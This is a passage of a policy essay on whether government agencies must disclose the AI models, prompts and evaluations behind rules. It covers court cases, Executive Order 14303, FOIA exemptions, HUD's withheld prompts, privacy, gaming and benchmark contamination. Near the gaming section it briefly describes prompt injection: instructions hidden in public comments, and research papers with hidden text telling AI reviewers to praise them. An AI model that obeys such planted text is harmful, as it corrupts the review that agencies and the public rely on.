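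The second leading case concerned a computer model. In 2005 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration decided to let truck drivers drive up to 11 hours a day, one more than the old limit, and restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off. It justified the change with a model of how crash risk rises with time at the wheel, but released the model's method only with the final rule.

Accident records showed that fatigue played a part in 4.4 percent of fatal truck crashes in the tenth hour of driving, 9.6 percent in the eleventh, and 25 percent in all hours from the thirteenth on, which were grouped together. The agency estimated risk from a smooth curve fitted to these points, but it plotted the 25 percent at hour 17 instead of hour 13. This made the curve rise more gradually and pass well below the recorded figure at hour 11. As a result, the model treated the eleventh hour as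 only about 30 percent riskier than the tenth, when the records showed the risk more than doubling.

The agency's lawyers eventually explained that drivers in those late crashes had been at the wheel for about 17 hours on average. That may be a good reason, but it appeared in neither the rule nor the analysis behind it. The D.C. Circuit struck down both provisions in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007) because the agency had neither disclosed its method in time for comment nor explained it. Deciding where to plot one point is like deciding what to do with a language model's unreadable replies, because someone makes the choice in a few minutes and readers can't see it in the published result.

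An agency can't meet its duty to disclose a study by publishing it with the awkward parts blacked out. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved rules for internet service over power lines, which can interfere with radio. It relied on five sets of field tests by its own engineers and released them with passages missing, saying these were internal staff opinions it hadn't relied on. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit read the full pages in private and found that the missing passages included summaries of test data and conclusions about the method. The court ordered the FCC to release the complete studies for comment but didn't strike down the rules.

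The amateur radio operators who had sued got the missing passages a year later, after a FOIA request. According to their association, ARRL (2009), the FCC had left in an executive's remark that his company's system would have passed if the distance had been measured differently, but had removed its own staff's note calling the remark "invalid". It had also deleted a finding from another study that emissions had not noticeably weakened 230 metres along the line. One of the main points in dispute was how quickly interference fades with distance. ARRL won the case and chose its own examples, but it quotes the pages, and the deleted passages are hard to read as mere staff opinion.

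The same case showed how fragile the duty is. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the panel and now on the Supreme Court, accepted the order only because precedent bound him. He wrote that the duty "cannot be squared with the text" of the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the Supreme Court had told lower courts in 1978 to stop inventing procedures for agencies. The majority answered that it was only applying the Act's existing requirement of notice and comment. Judge David Tatel added that the Act tells courts to review "the whole record", which a court can't do if the agency has removed the evidence against itself. If the Supreme Court ever adopts Kavanaugh's view, Tatel's argument may be the remaining basis for the duty. But Tatel conceded that an agency can keep a staff study out of the record by declining to rely on it.

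The D.C. Circuit still enforced the duty in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023). The commission had in effect banned accessible cords on custom-made blinds because young children can strangle themselves in them. Its estimate of the benefits relied on 209 deaths and near misses, and for 123 of these it couldn't tell whether the blind was custom-made or ready-made. It never published the incident reports. A trade association got about a third of them through FOIA, heavily redacted, and got a summary spreadsheet only after it sued.

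The commission said it withheld the reports to protect the victims' privacy. The court replied that the commission could have removed the sensitive details and published the rest, and struck down the rule partly for this reason. The commission could not rely on *American Trucking* because it had the reports in its own files, just as an agency that runs its own language model has the prompt and the outputs. The association still had to show that it would have had something useful to say about the data, and a challenger to an AI analysis would face the same test.

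### Which uses of AI does the duty cover?

None of these cases involved a language model. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that the rule for computer models also applies to language models, so an agency has to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it trusts them. They mainly have in mind an extreme case, in which AI picks the rules to change, writes the justification and answers the comments with little review by officials. In 2025, DOGE proposed something close to this, with 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. Ascher and Lewis leave open how far their standards apply to more modest uses.

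The duty to disclose is clearest where AI produces evidence. If an agency set a limit on a chemical based on a model's prediction of whether it is toxic, the prediction would be technical data like the data at issue in the cement and trucking cases. There seems to be little reason for a court to treat it differently because the model was a newer type.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to judge an AI-drafted rule by its published reasoning. If the agency weighs the evidence, answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, a court is unlikely to ask who or what wrote it, unless something else makes the judges suspicious. If the reasoning is bad, the rule will fail whether or not AI helped to write it. But learning that AI helped to produce an agency's reasons may lead a judge who already doubts them to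 rule against the agency. Jones and Ünel still advise agencies to disclose the model, its supplier, the inputs and the review process, and to invite comments on these choices.

Comment sorting is a harder case, and there are two good arguments that the disclosure duty doesn't cover it. First, the duty exists so that people can comment on the evidence for a proposal, but an agency sorts comments after the comment period has closed. Second, in an earlier FCC case that the D.C. Circuit discussed in 2008, the agency did not have to release staff analysis that was merely "cogitations upon the evidence" already in the record. Comments are in the public record, so an agency could describe a model's summary of them as staff thinking about that record. However, nobody had objected in time in the FCC case, which weakens it as a precedent.

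An agency must consider the public comments on a proposed rule, and Ascher and Lewis quote a D.C. Circuit warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach that obligation. A court can't tell whether a summary is skewed without seeing it. But a challenger can win without the summary by finding a significant argument in the comments that the final rule never answered. So a commenter probably can't count on the duty to consider comments to get the prompt used to sort them, and would do better to look for an unanswered argument.

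An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that agencies and courts need information on how a model was trained, so that they can judge whether it absorbed factors the law forbids an agency to consider. It also argues that government procurement rules hinder access to this information. The essay is concerned with bias that might affect thousands of labels, rather than one mislabelled letter. Testing the model directly for that bias, for example by changing only the sex of the letter writer, would probably be quicker than getting the training data from a vendor.

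### Asking about one rule

Commenters can ask for disclosure without waiting for a court to settle any of this. Ascher thinks an agency is probably obliged to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure, even if it isn't obliged to disclose.

In 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which underlies its climate rules for vehicles. The agency had also posted a general statement that it may use AI to help it read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings and other agency actions", and promised human supervision throughout (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reports that environmental groups demanded a "detailed disclosure" of any AI used in the repeal. The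 groups argued that failing to disclose this would violate procedural requirements and remove a safeguard against error.

The groups had a point about the general statement, because a reader can't tell from "may use" and "certain rulemakings" whether a model read the comments on the repeal, let alone which model or with what prompt. Cary Coglianese told Chemnick that the need for transparency grows as AI comes closer to making, or even informing, major policy decisions.

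### Executive Order 14303

President Trump's order of May 23, 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), could reach further than the courts have, since it applies to agency decisions in general and not only to rules. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers "scientific information", which it defines to include data, models and analyses in fields from engineering to the social sciences and statistics. A language model's output could easily fit that definition.

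Section 4(b) requires agency heads to publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind "influential" scientific information that the agency produces or uses. Information is influential if the agency "reasonably assesses" that it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions, so the agency decides what counts. It has to publish only what it possesses, so an agency using a hosted model wouldn't have to publish the vendor's parameters. The order does not apply to "non-scientific aspects" of a decision, and an official could argue that a tally of supporters and opponents is one of those.

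Agencies must also publish the models and analyses they used to produce influential information, including any source code. The order also limits Exemption 5, the part of FOIA that protects internal deliberation. Employees can't use it to withhold such models unless the head of the agency first notifies the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and then authorises the withholding in writing. It is unclear whether a prompt is part of a "model". A prompt is like source code in that changing it changes the results, but an agency might call it an instruction to software that staff use and claim the exemption as before.

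The order has wide exceptions. Agencies publish only "to the extent practicable", and the order leaves in place policies that protect national security, sensitive personal information and confidential business information. It also exempts risk models that agencies use to guide or target enforcement. An agency head can ask the White House budget office to waive any requirement for good cause. Agency heads also decide how far the requirements apply to foreign, military, national security and homeland security matters.

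Nobody outside the government can enforce the order. Section 7 sends alleged violations to an internal process under a political appointee chosen by the agency head, and makes this the only way to address them unless another law requires otherwise. Under Section 9, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A later president could also revoke the order. It makes data transparency one of the qualities staff consider when they weigh scientific evidence, and this clause may matter more in practice than the duty to publish. The clause resembles the EPA's 2021 rule but is weaker.

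The Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* explains to FOIA officers what the order changes. Agencies should still apply the exemptions for classified material, information that another statute protects, confidential commercial information and personal privacy. The order limits Exemption 5 only for models, but the department's summary seems to extend the limit to influential information and analyses. If so, a prompt would be easier to get. A requester who is refused can still sue under FOIA, but the court would presumably apply the statute rather than the order's stricter limit, so an official who ignored that limit would answer only to the agency.

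On June 23, 2025, the White House science office followed with *Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science in the Conduct & Management of Scientific Activities*, which gave each agency until August 22 to report how it planned to comply.

### AI inventories

Congress separately requires agencies to list their uses of AI, and the White House budget office combines the lists. The combined list it released in April 2026 had 3,611 uses, 70 percent more than the one from the last year of the Biden administration.

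Agencies have to do more for uses they classify as "high impact", including some consultation with the public. But Sanders and Schneier found that agencies apply the label inconsistently. Agencies had not applied it to the department of health's tool for scanning grant applications, a planned system that would listen to calls to a veterans' crisis line and assess the caller's suicide risk, or a test of AI for controlling nuclear reactors. Sanders and Schneier think any of these could be done responsibly, but that the public can't tell whether they are from a disclosure of a sentence or two.

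Agencies have also received stronger advice, which they are free to ignore. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The conference suggested that agencies "might prioritize transparency" to make their AI systems more legitimate or to help outsiders review decisions that rely on them.

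### Other countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and found that only 18 percent, or about 24, require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. No other measure in the index scored lower. Far more countries, 58 percent, have some kind of framework on AI transparency in general, but in most of them the researchers found no evidence that it was being put into practice.

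The stronger rules mostly protect people who are subject to decisions made with a computer's help. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the impact of such systems and publish information about them, and the country has had a public register of AI uses since 2025. A 2016 French law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm automated a decision about them, let them appeal to a human, and release the algorithm on request. Colombia's 2025 directive requires state bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. The Canadian and French duties would probably not cover a system that sorts comments on a proposed rule, because it doesn't decide anyone's individual case.

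Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is government policy and not a statute, calls for central departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a public database in which public authorities register their use of "high-risk" systems, though entries for policing, migration and border control are kept in a section the public can't see. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding on welfare benefits and screening job applicants, but not analysing responses to a consultation.

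Since 2024, Australia has required most federal bodies to publish an "AI transparency statement" on their websites. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the sites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. The median statement was 498 words long and required roughly university-level reading ability. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, but a quarter didn't discuss how the agency's AI might affect the public.

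Some of the gaps come from the definition of AI. The tax office doesn't count analytics that follow fixed rules, but Pan and colleagues point out that a rule can itself come from data. If staff train a model on past cases and then turn what it learned into a fixed formula, the statement leaves out the formula, even though it keeps any errors from the training data. Welfare agencies said that a human makes the final decision, but generally didn't explain how that person reviews the machine's work or how often they overrule it. Many agencies listed Microsoft's Copilot as their main AI tool. The entry shows what software staff have, but not whether they use it to fix a typo or to summarise a brief for a minister.

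A Dutch court required more disclosure than any of these registers do. The Dutch government uses software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas, and officials relied on the results when they granted permits. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, found that people contesting such decisions risked being unable to see how the software reached its results, which put them at a disadvantage against the government in court. It ruled that ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without being asked, so that outsiders can check and dispute them. The ruling concerned permits and didn't deal with language models, but an official who writes a list of topics into a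 prompt and tells a model to sort every comment under one of them is making the same kind of choice.

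## Which reasons for secrecy hold up?

Most of these disclosure duties have exceptions, which officials and vendors defend on five main grounds: staff need to think candidly, companies have trade secrets, people are entitled to privacy, applicants would game a published rule, and a test measures little once it is published. Each ground is a good reason to withhold some parts of an AI system, but agencies sometimes use one to withhold far more than it justifies.

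### Candid deliberation

Exemption 5 of FOIA covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a private party could not get from the agency in a lawsuit. The exemption brings the usual courtroom privileges into FOIA, including those for lawyers' advice. The most important for AI is the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and discussion before a decision. Mulvey, Aponte and Rossini's *Exemption 5* gives three purposes for this privilege. It lets staff offer frank opinions without fear of public scrutiny, prevents proposals from getting out too early, and keeps the public from mistaking a rejected argument for the real reason behind a decision.

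The deliberative process privilege doesn't generally cover factual material, and it lapses after 25 years. Since 2016, an agency withholding a record has also needed a specific reason to expect harm from its release. Even then, the agency can choose to release the record, because FOIA's exemptions permit withholding but don't require it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains.

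An official who types a question into a chatbot may well be thinking aloud. For example, one who wonders whether a housing rule goes further than Congress intended might ask six different ways, dislike the answers and drop the idea. If those questions could end up in a newspaper, the official might not ask them, or might ask them on a personal phone.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has applied this argument very broadly. In 2025, DOGE staff there promoted an AI tool called SweetREX. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the slides they showed to employees. The tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But DOGE's written instructions told staff that "the proposed regulatory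 eliminations are the default case", and that anyone who disagreed should give a rationale in a spreadsheet column. DOGE also claimed that the tool could review more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for people. A former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", because even rushed reviews there often took weeks.

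HUD released those documents under FOIA to Democracy Forward, a nonprofit legal group. They don't show whether HUD changed any rule because of the tool, and HUD's inventory of its AI uses doesn't list it. The prompts might have shown what the tool looked for, but HUD kept them back. It withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI, nearly all under Exemption 5, according to WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, published on July 14, 2026. The names of some files and HUD's reasons for withholding them are public:

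| File | Reason HUD gave |
|---|---|
| Prompt.pdf | "deliberation of AI prompt" |
| GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx | "deliberative AI input" |
| DFR Template_Workflow Prompt Directory (3).pdf | "deliberation of regulatory changes" and "presidential communications privilege" |

Courts recognize the presidential privilege but generally confine it to the president and close advisers. Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, says that HUD had no apparent legal precedent for treating prompts as deliberation. She argues that if the claim succeeds, agencies could hide any policy that involved an algorithm. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told WIRED that FOIA has no AI exemption, and that talking to a chatbot can't count as deliberation because computers are "not entitled to candor".

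Davisson is right that the privilege exists to protect people, but his argument doesn't settle much. Officials started from the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion in the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025), a ruling on a request for the ChatGPT histories of the Louisville mayor's office. They reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so typing into it is like writing on a notepad, and Kentucky law exempts notes. They treated the outputs as drafts because Louisville's policy requires a person to review everything the chatbot produces.

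*“Preliminary” by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026) advises agencies that want to release only finished products to adopt policies of this kind. But a safeguard meant to protect the public then also hides the evidence of whether anyone applied it, so a city could get the secrecy by promising a review that nobody carries out. *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (WPSU, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's records office also largely sided with the state over employees' ChatGPT logs in February 2026. In Washington state, by contrast, a reporter got thousands of pages of chats from local officials.

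Pennsylvania did release one chat, in which an employee asked for a summary of an article on zoning reform. Similar language later appeared in the governor's housing plan. His administration said the summary had no meaningful influence on the plan. That may be true, since the ideas are common, but an outsider who sees only one chat can't check.

Another objection to HUD's claim is that Exemption 5 covers only records inside the government, and a prompt sent to a hosted model goes to a company. Courts do treat some outside consultants as insiders, although the D.C. Circuit refused in 2024 to treat congressional staff this way when they had their own stake in the matter. A chatbot vendor rarely has a stake in a housing rule, so this objection would probably fail. Judges disagree about how private exchanges with chatbots are. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026) describes two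 federal rulings from February 2026, both about people preparing for their own court cases. One judge held that a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not confidential, partly because the vendor's terms allowed it to train on them. The other protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT logs because ChatGPT is a tool.

It makes more sense to judge a prompt by what it did. A prompt that an agency runs on 40,000 comments, or on every housing regulation, is an order that was carried out. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) summarises an Air Force case in which a federal judge let officials withhold questions, advice and back-and-forth about an investigation, but not instructions from superiors to subordinates, because "directions to deliberate" are not themselves deliberation. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning fits a working prompt quite well. National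 Archives guidance draws a similar line for record-keeping, under which saved prompts are likely to be federal records if staff circulate them or use them officially for more than personal convenience.

HUD has also weakened its own case for secrecy. According to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, HUD released, unredacted, an attachment on its "deregulation goal" that Scott Langmack of DOGE had forwarded. The public can read what DOGE told employees to do with the recommendations, but not what it told the model to do to produce them. It is hard to see why releasing the instructions to the model would harm candour when releasing the instructions to employees did not.

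Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, gave WIRED a partial defence of secrecy. When he reviews a policy, he may search Google to see how others have handled it, and he doesn't disclose that. He thinks much of the work people do with chatbots is similarly deliberative, since it often takes several prompts to work through a problem. But he also said that agencies should disclose when they use AI to assess policy. His comparison fits an official exploring an idea better than it fits a prompt saved under the name "Workflow Prompt Directory", which sounds like something staff were meant to reuse.

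Draft prompts are the difficult case because they are the most deliberative part of the work but can also show that staff chose a prompt because of the results it gave. An agency could publish the final prompt in full, the number of versions it tried and the results of each, and still withhold the emails in which staff argued about the wording.

HUD's position is also hard to reconcile with the limit that Executive Order 14303 puts on Exemption 5. The order might not cover a prompt for reading regulations, but one of the withheld files appears to concern economic analysis, which is much closer to what the order covers. WIRED doesn't report that the head of HUD gave the written authorisation the order requires.

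Democracy Forward has sued HUD twice over AI records. The first suit named HUD and the State Department, and the second, filed on October 1, 2025, named HUD and three other agencies. In the second suit's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025), the group also seeks every prompt that OPM used on the comments about its civil service rule. OPM had acknowledged that request in June but sent nothing more. In its January 30 answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the government denies any violation and argues that the group can't compel the release of exempt records. WIRED doesn't say which suit the withheld HUD files belong to, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are exempt.

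Like HUD, the White House cyber office has relied on the exemption. In October 2026 it withheld all 60 pages it had found on the government's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page text of the framework, dated July 31, which the office withheld partly under Exemption 5. An official reportedly described the framework as complete by August 1. If it was, the office would have trouble calling the final text part of a discussion before a decision, though it also cited exemptions for classified material and for information that other statutes protect.

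The British government has released a minister's ChatGPT prompts. In January 2025, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the whole ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and the department refused. A second request, for what he had asked in his official capacity, succeeded within a month. The department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains both his questions and the answers. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter and "quantum". The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* points out that British ministers' search histories stay private, on the ground that a search doesn't produce new information. This weakens Fagan's comparison with Google, at least in Britain. But Kyle's questions were mostly background reading,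 so the release doesn't show that a British department would hand over a prompt it had used to choose which rules to repeal.

### Trade secrets

A company that spends heavily to train a model could lose much of its advantage if competitors could download the weights. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside sources. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a company no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and the government assured the company of privacy.

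An agency that obtained a model's weights from someone else has a sound reason to withhold them, and doing so hinders outsiders little, since they can check the agency's labels without the weights. The same reason is a poor one for withholding a prompt that agency staff wrote.

The case for keeping a vendor's system prompt secret falls in between. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude chatbots since August 2024, and xAI put Grok's online in May 2025, so publication evidently doesn't ruin a large vendor. A small firm that sells a carefully written prompt on top of someone else's model has a better case, because the prompt may be most of its product. But that prompt might also contain the choices that matter most to the public, such as the definition of a grant that conflicts with the administration's policies. An agency could avoid the problem by writing those definitions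 itself or buying the right to publish them.

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. An agency that accepted such a clause for an AI tool would need that permission to publish its own evaluation. These are called DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Government policy can also limit what agencies ask vendors for. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, on what it calls "woke AI", lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and directs agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. That level of disclosure seems about right for checking an AI analysis, though the order addresses ideological bias and doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive.

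The best objection to trade secrecy is that it keeps people from contesting decisions about themselves. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas considered the scores that Houston's school district used to dismiss teachers. The vendor kept its method secret, so the teachers could not check whether their scores were right. The judge thought the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using the scores and let the vendor keep its secrets.

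The EU Court of Justice took another approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check judged her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, claimed its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. The formula alone would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

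A firm that claims a trade secret in such a case has to show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the claim against the person's rights. Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a business secret, but the court held that a country can't decide the question in advance. The right belongs to people whose own data went into an automated decision, so it wouldn't help a commenter whose letter a model had misfiled. But the reasoning would apply well to a welfare claimant or a job applicant, and a vendor can't block access just by calling something secret.

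### Privacy

Privacy is the strongest of the five reasons where it applies. Nobody should publish inmates' files to check the prison forecasts. In most rulemakings, though, the comments are already public, so an agency that withholds a model's labels for them protects very little privacy.

The case for keeping staff chat logs secret is more mixed. Local officials in Washington state used ChatGPT to answer emails from residents, so the logs may include those residents' problems. An official may also use one account for work and personal questions. The British requester avoided the personal questions by narrowing the second request to Kyle's official use, and an agency could make such narrowing unnecessary by giving staff separate work accounts.

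The usual remedy is to remove names and other identifying details. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to newspapers that were suing it. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost again in December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), the judge relied on both the de-identification and a protective order, which restricts what the newspapers can do with the logs. The ruling supports giving de-identified logs to a few people under restrictions, but not posting them online. The law firm Jones Walker notes that another judge in the case stressed that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That reasoning is weaker for people applying for housing aid, who have much less choice about sharing their information.

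Removing names protects people less than it used to. Dockery identified one man in the Six Cities data by reading obituaries, which took some effort for each person. Language models can do similar work for many people at once. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used models to match anonymous online accounts to people or to other accounts, based only on what the users had written. In their best results, the models found up to 68 percent of the true matches, and about 90 percent of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Those users had written a lot, and a two-line comment reveals less. But a long letter to an agency that mentions a disability, an employer and a small town may identify its writer even without a name.

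Privacy can justify withholding the inputs and any outputs that repeat them, but not the prompt, the error rates or the definition of the categories. EPIC and another advocacy group raised a related objection to HUD's notice about a proposed AI tool that would use sensitive data, saying it lacked significant details about the system's accuracy and security. The sensitivity of the data is a reason to disclose more about both.

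### Gaming

If a tax authority published the exact pattern that triggers an audit, cheats would avoid it and keep cheating. FOIA exempts law enforcement methods whose release could help people get around the law, and Executive Order 14303 makes a similar exception.

Colombia provides unusually clear evidence that the danger is real. In the 1990s the government used a household survey to give families a poverty score, and those below a cutoff qualified for welfare programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp jump in the number of families just below the cutoff appeared at about the time the government gave the scoring formula to local officials. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Because local officials had the formula, keeping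 it from the public would not have prevented this. Camacho and Conover also found less manipulation in places with more community organisations.

FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) planned to have an AI system analyse every cheque that grant recipients write. If the system flagged payments above $10,000, for example, a dishonest recipient who knew this could avoid a flag by splitting a $12,000 payment into two cheques for $6,000. HUD would have good reason to keep that threshold secret, but not to hide how often the flags are wrong, especially as critics fear that the tool will hurt small organisations and become politicised.

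Gaming is a problem when a published rule measures a stand-in for what the government cares about, such as a payment size that often accompanies fraud. When the rule directly measures what the government cares about, people who adapt to it are complying. A safety inspector, for example, loses nothing by telling factories that exits must be clear. Agencies should therefore publish the criteria for a decision but may keep secret the red flags they use to find violations.

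The NEH prompt would fail this test because its question about DEI was itself the criterion. Applicants who knew the criterion would have reworded their descriptions, and DOGE would have had to say openly what it objected to.

The risk of gaming is also a reason to delay publishing the prompt more than a reason to keep it secret permanently. Once a comment period has closed, nobody can rewrite a comment to suit the prompt, so an agency can publish the prompt with the final rule. A campaign might study it before the next rule, but the worst it could easily do is write letters that fit the categories. A more serious trick is to hide instructions to the AI in a comment, which an organisation could do without having seen the prompt. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. Outsiders would have a better chance of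 noticing similar text in comments if they could see the AI's outputs.

### Test secrecy

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, the training text may include them, and a model's score then measures memorization as well as ability.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) examines whether models have memorised parts of SWE-bench, a well-known test in which a model has to fix real faults in public software projects. The researchers gave models only the written description of a fault and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76 percent correct on faults from the test, but at most 53 percent on faults from projects outside it. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the test uses popular projects that models know well anyway, and a description sometimes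 mentions the file. But a buyer who relied on the score would still overestimate how well the model would work on unfamiliar software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the most widely used version of the test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes.

The usual solution is a held-out test, whose questions the tester keeps private. This prevents leaks, but outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes or tell whether the questions resemble the work the system will do. When the vendor hosts the model, the tester also has to send it the questions every time the test is run, so their secrecy depends on the contract.

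People may also doubt the tester. Epoch AI, a research institute, built FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a striking score on it in December 2024, and it became widely known only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was building a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated, and its later models have scored much higher. But Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

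An agency that tests a comment sorter has an easier problem than Epoch did, because every new rule brings new comments that no model can have seen in training. The agency can publish its test comments, labels and scores with the final rule. It loses nothing if the labels later end up in training data, because it will need new test cases for the next rule anyway. Secrecy makes sense for a test that an agency reuses, such as a fixed set of fraud cases for comparing vendors. Even then, the agency can publish a few sample questions, explain how it chose the rest, and release the old set after replacing it.

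## How could openness rules shut out evidence or protect incumbents?

An agency's opponents can use an openness requirement to exclude a good analysis without finding a mistake in it, although the agency can also use secrecy to protect a bad one.

In an invented example, four studies have measured how much a chemical raises the rate of asthma. Two are large and use confidential medical records. Each finds an effect of 0.08, or 8 percent more asthma, with a standard error of 0.02. (The standard error shows how far chance is likely to have moved a result, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.) The other two are small and use public data. They find effects of 0.03 and 0.01, each with a standard error of 0.03.

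To combine the four, an analyst normally lets the precise studies count for more, by giving each a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error. That is 2,500 for each large study and about 1,111 for each small one. The analyst then multiplies every effect by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

(2,500 × 0.08 + 2,500 × 0.08 + 1,111 × 0.03 + 1,111 × 0.01) / 7,222 = 444 / 7,222 ≈ 0.06

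The standard error of the combined estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 0.012, so the effect is clearly above zero.

If a rule removes the confidential pair, the estimate falls to 44 / 2,222, or 0.02, and the standard error rises to 0.021. The agency can no longer tell the effect from zero. A milder rule might halve the weight of the confidential studies to 1,250 each, giving 244 / 4,722, or about 0.05. The standard error would then hardly change from its original value, because the studies are as precise as before.

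| Treatment of the confidential pair | Combined effect | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Half weight | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Dropped | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

Halving the weight still leaves a finding of harm, but it lowers the estimate by about a sixth even though nobody has found an error. If the agency bases a limit on the size of the effect, the limit will probably be looser.

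The example is skewed because the confidential studies happen to find the larger effect. But excluding them could matter even if all four studies had found 0.04. With all the evidence, the range would run from 0.02 to 0.06. Without the confidential pair, it would widen enough to barely include zero, and an agency that has to show harm before it can act might be unable to act. Losing evidence therefore tends to help incumbents, meaning those who benefit from the status quo, such as a regulated firm, an established AI vendor or an agency defending its decision.

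The confidential studies could still be wrong. The gap between 0.08 and 0.02 is larger than chance would usually produce, and 0.02 might be nearer the truth if both large studies used the same faulty exposure figures. Someone has to examine the records to find out, and dropping the studies or halving their weight doesn't make anyone do that.

### Tobacco, atrazine and "sound science"

The Shelby Amendment on access to federally funded data grew out of the air-pollution dispute, but the cigarette company Philip Morris also wanted a law like it. In the late 1990s the company was trying to dispute the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how it campaigned for laws that would let industry obtain confidential research data and reanalyse them by quality standards that industry had written. The company formed coalitions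 with other firms, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted language for the laws.

According to *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005), an announcement from the researchers' university, UCSF, the evidence came from once-secret internal tobacco industry documents. These are good evidence of what Philip Morris wanted but weaker evidence of what it achieved, since Senator Shelby had his own reason to act, and Baba and her colleagues conclude only that the industry "played a role".

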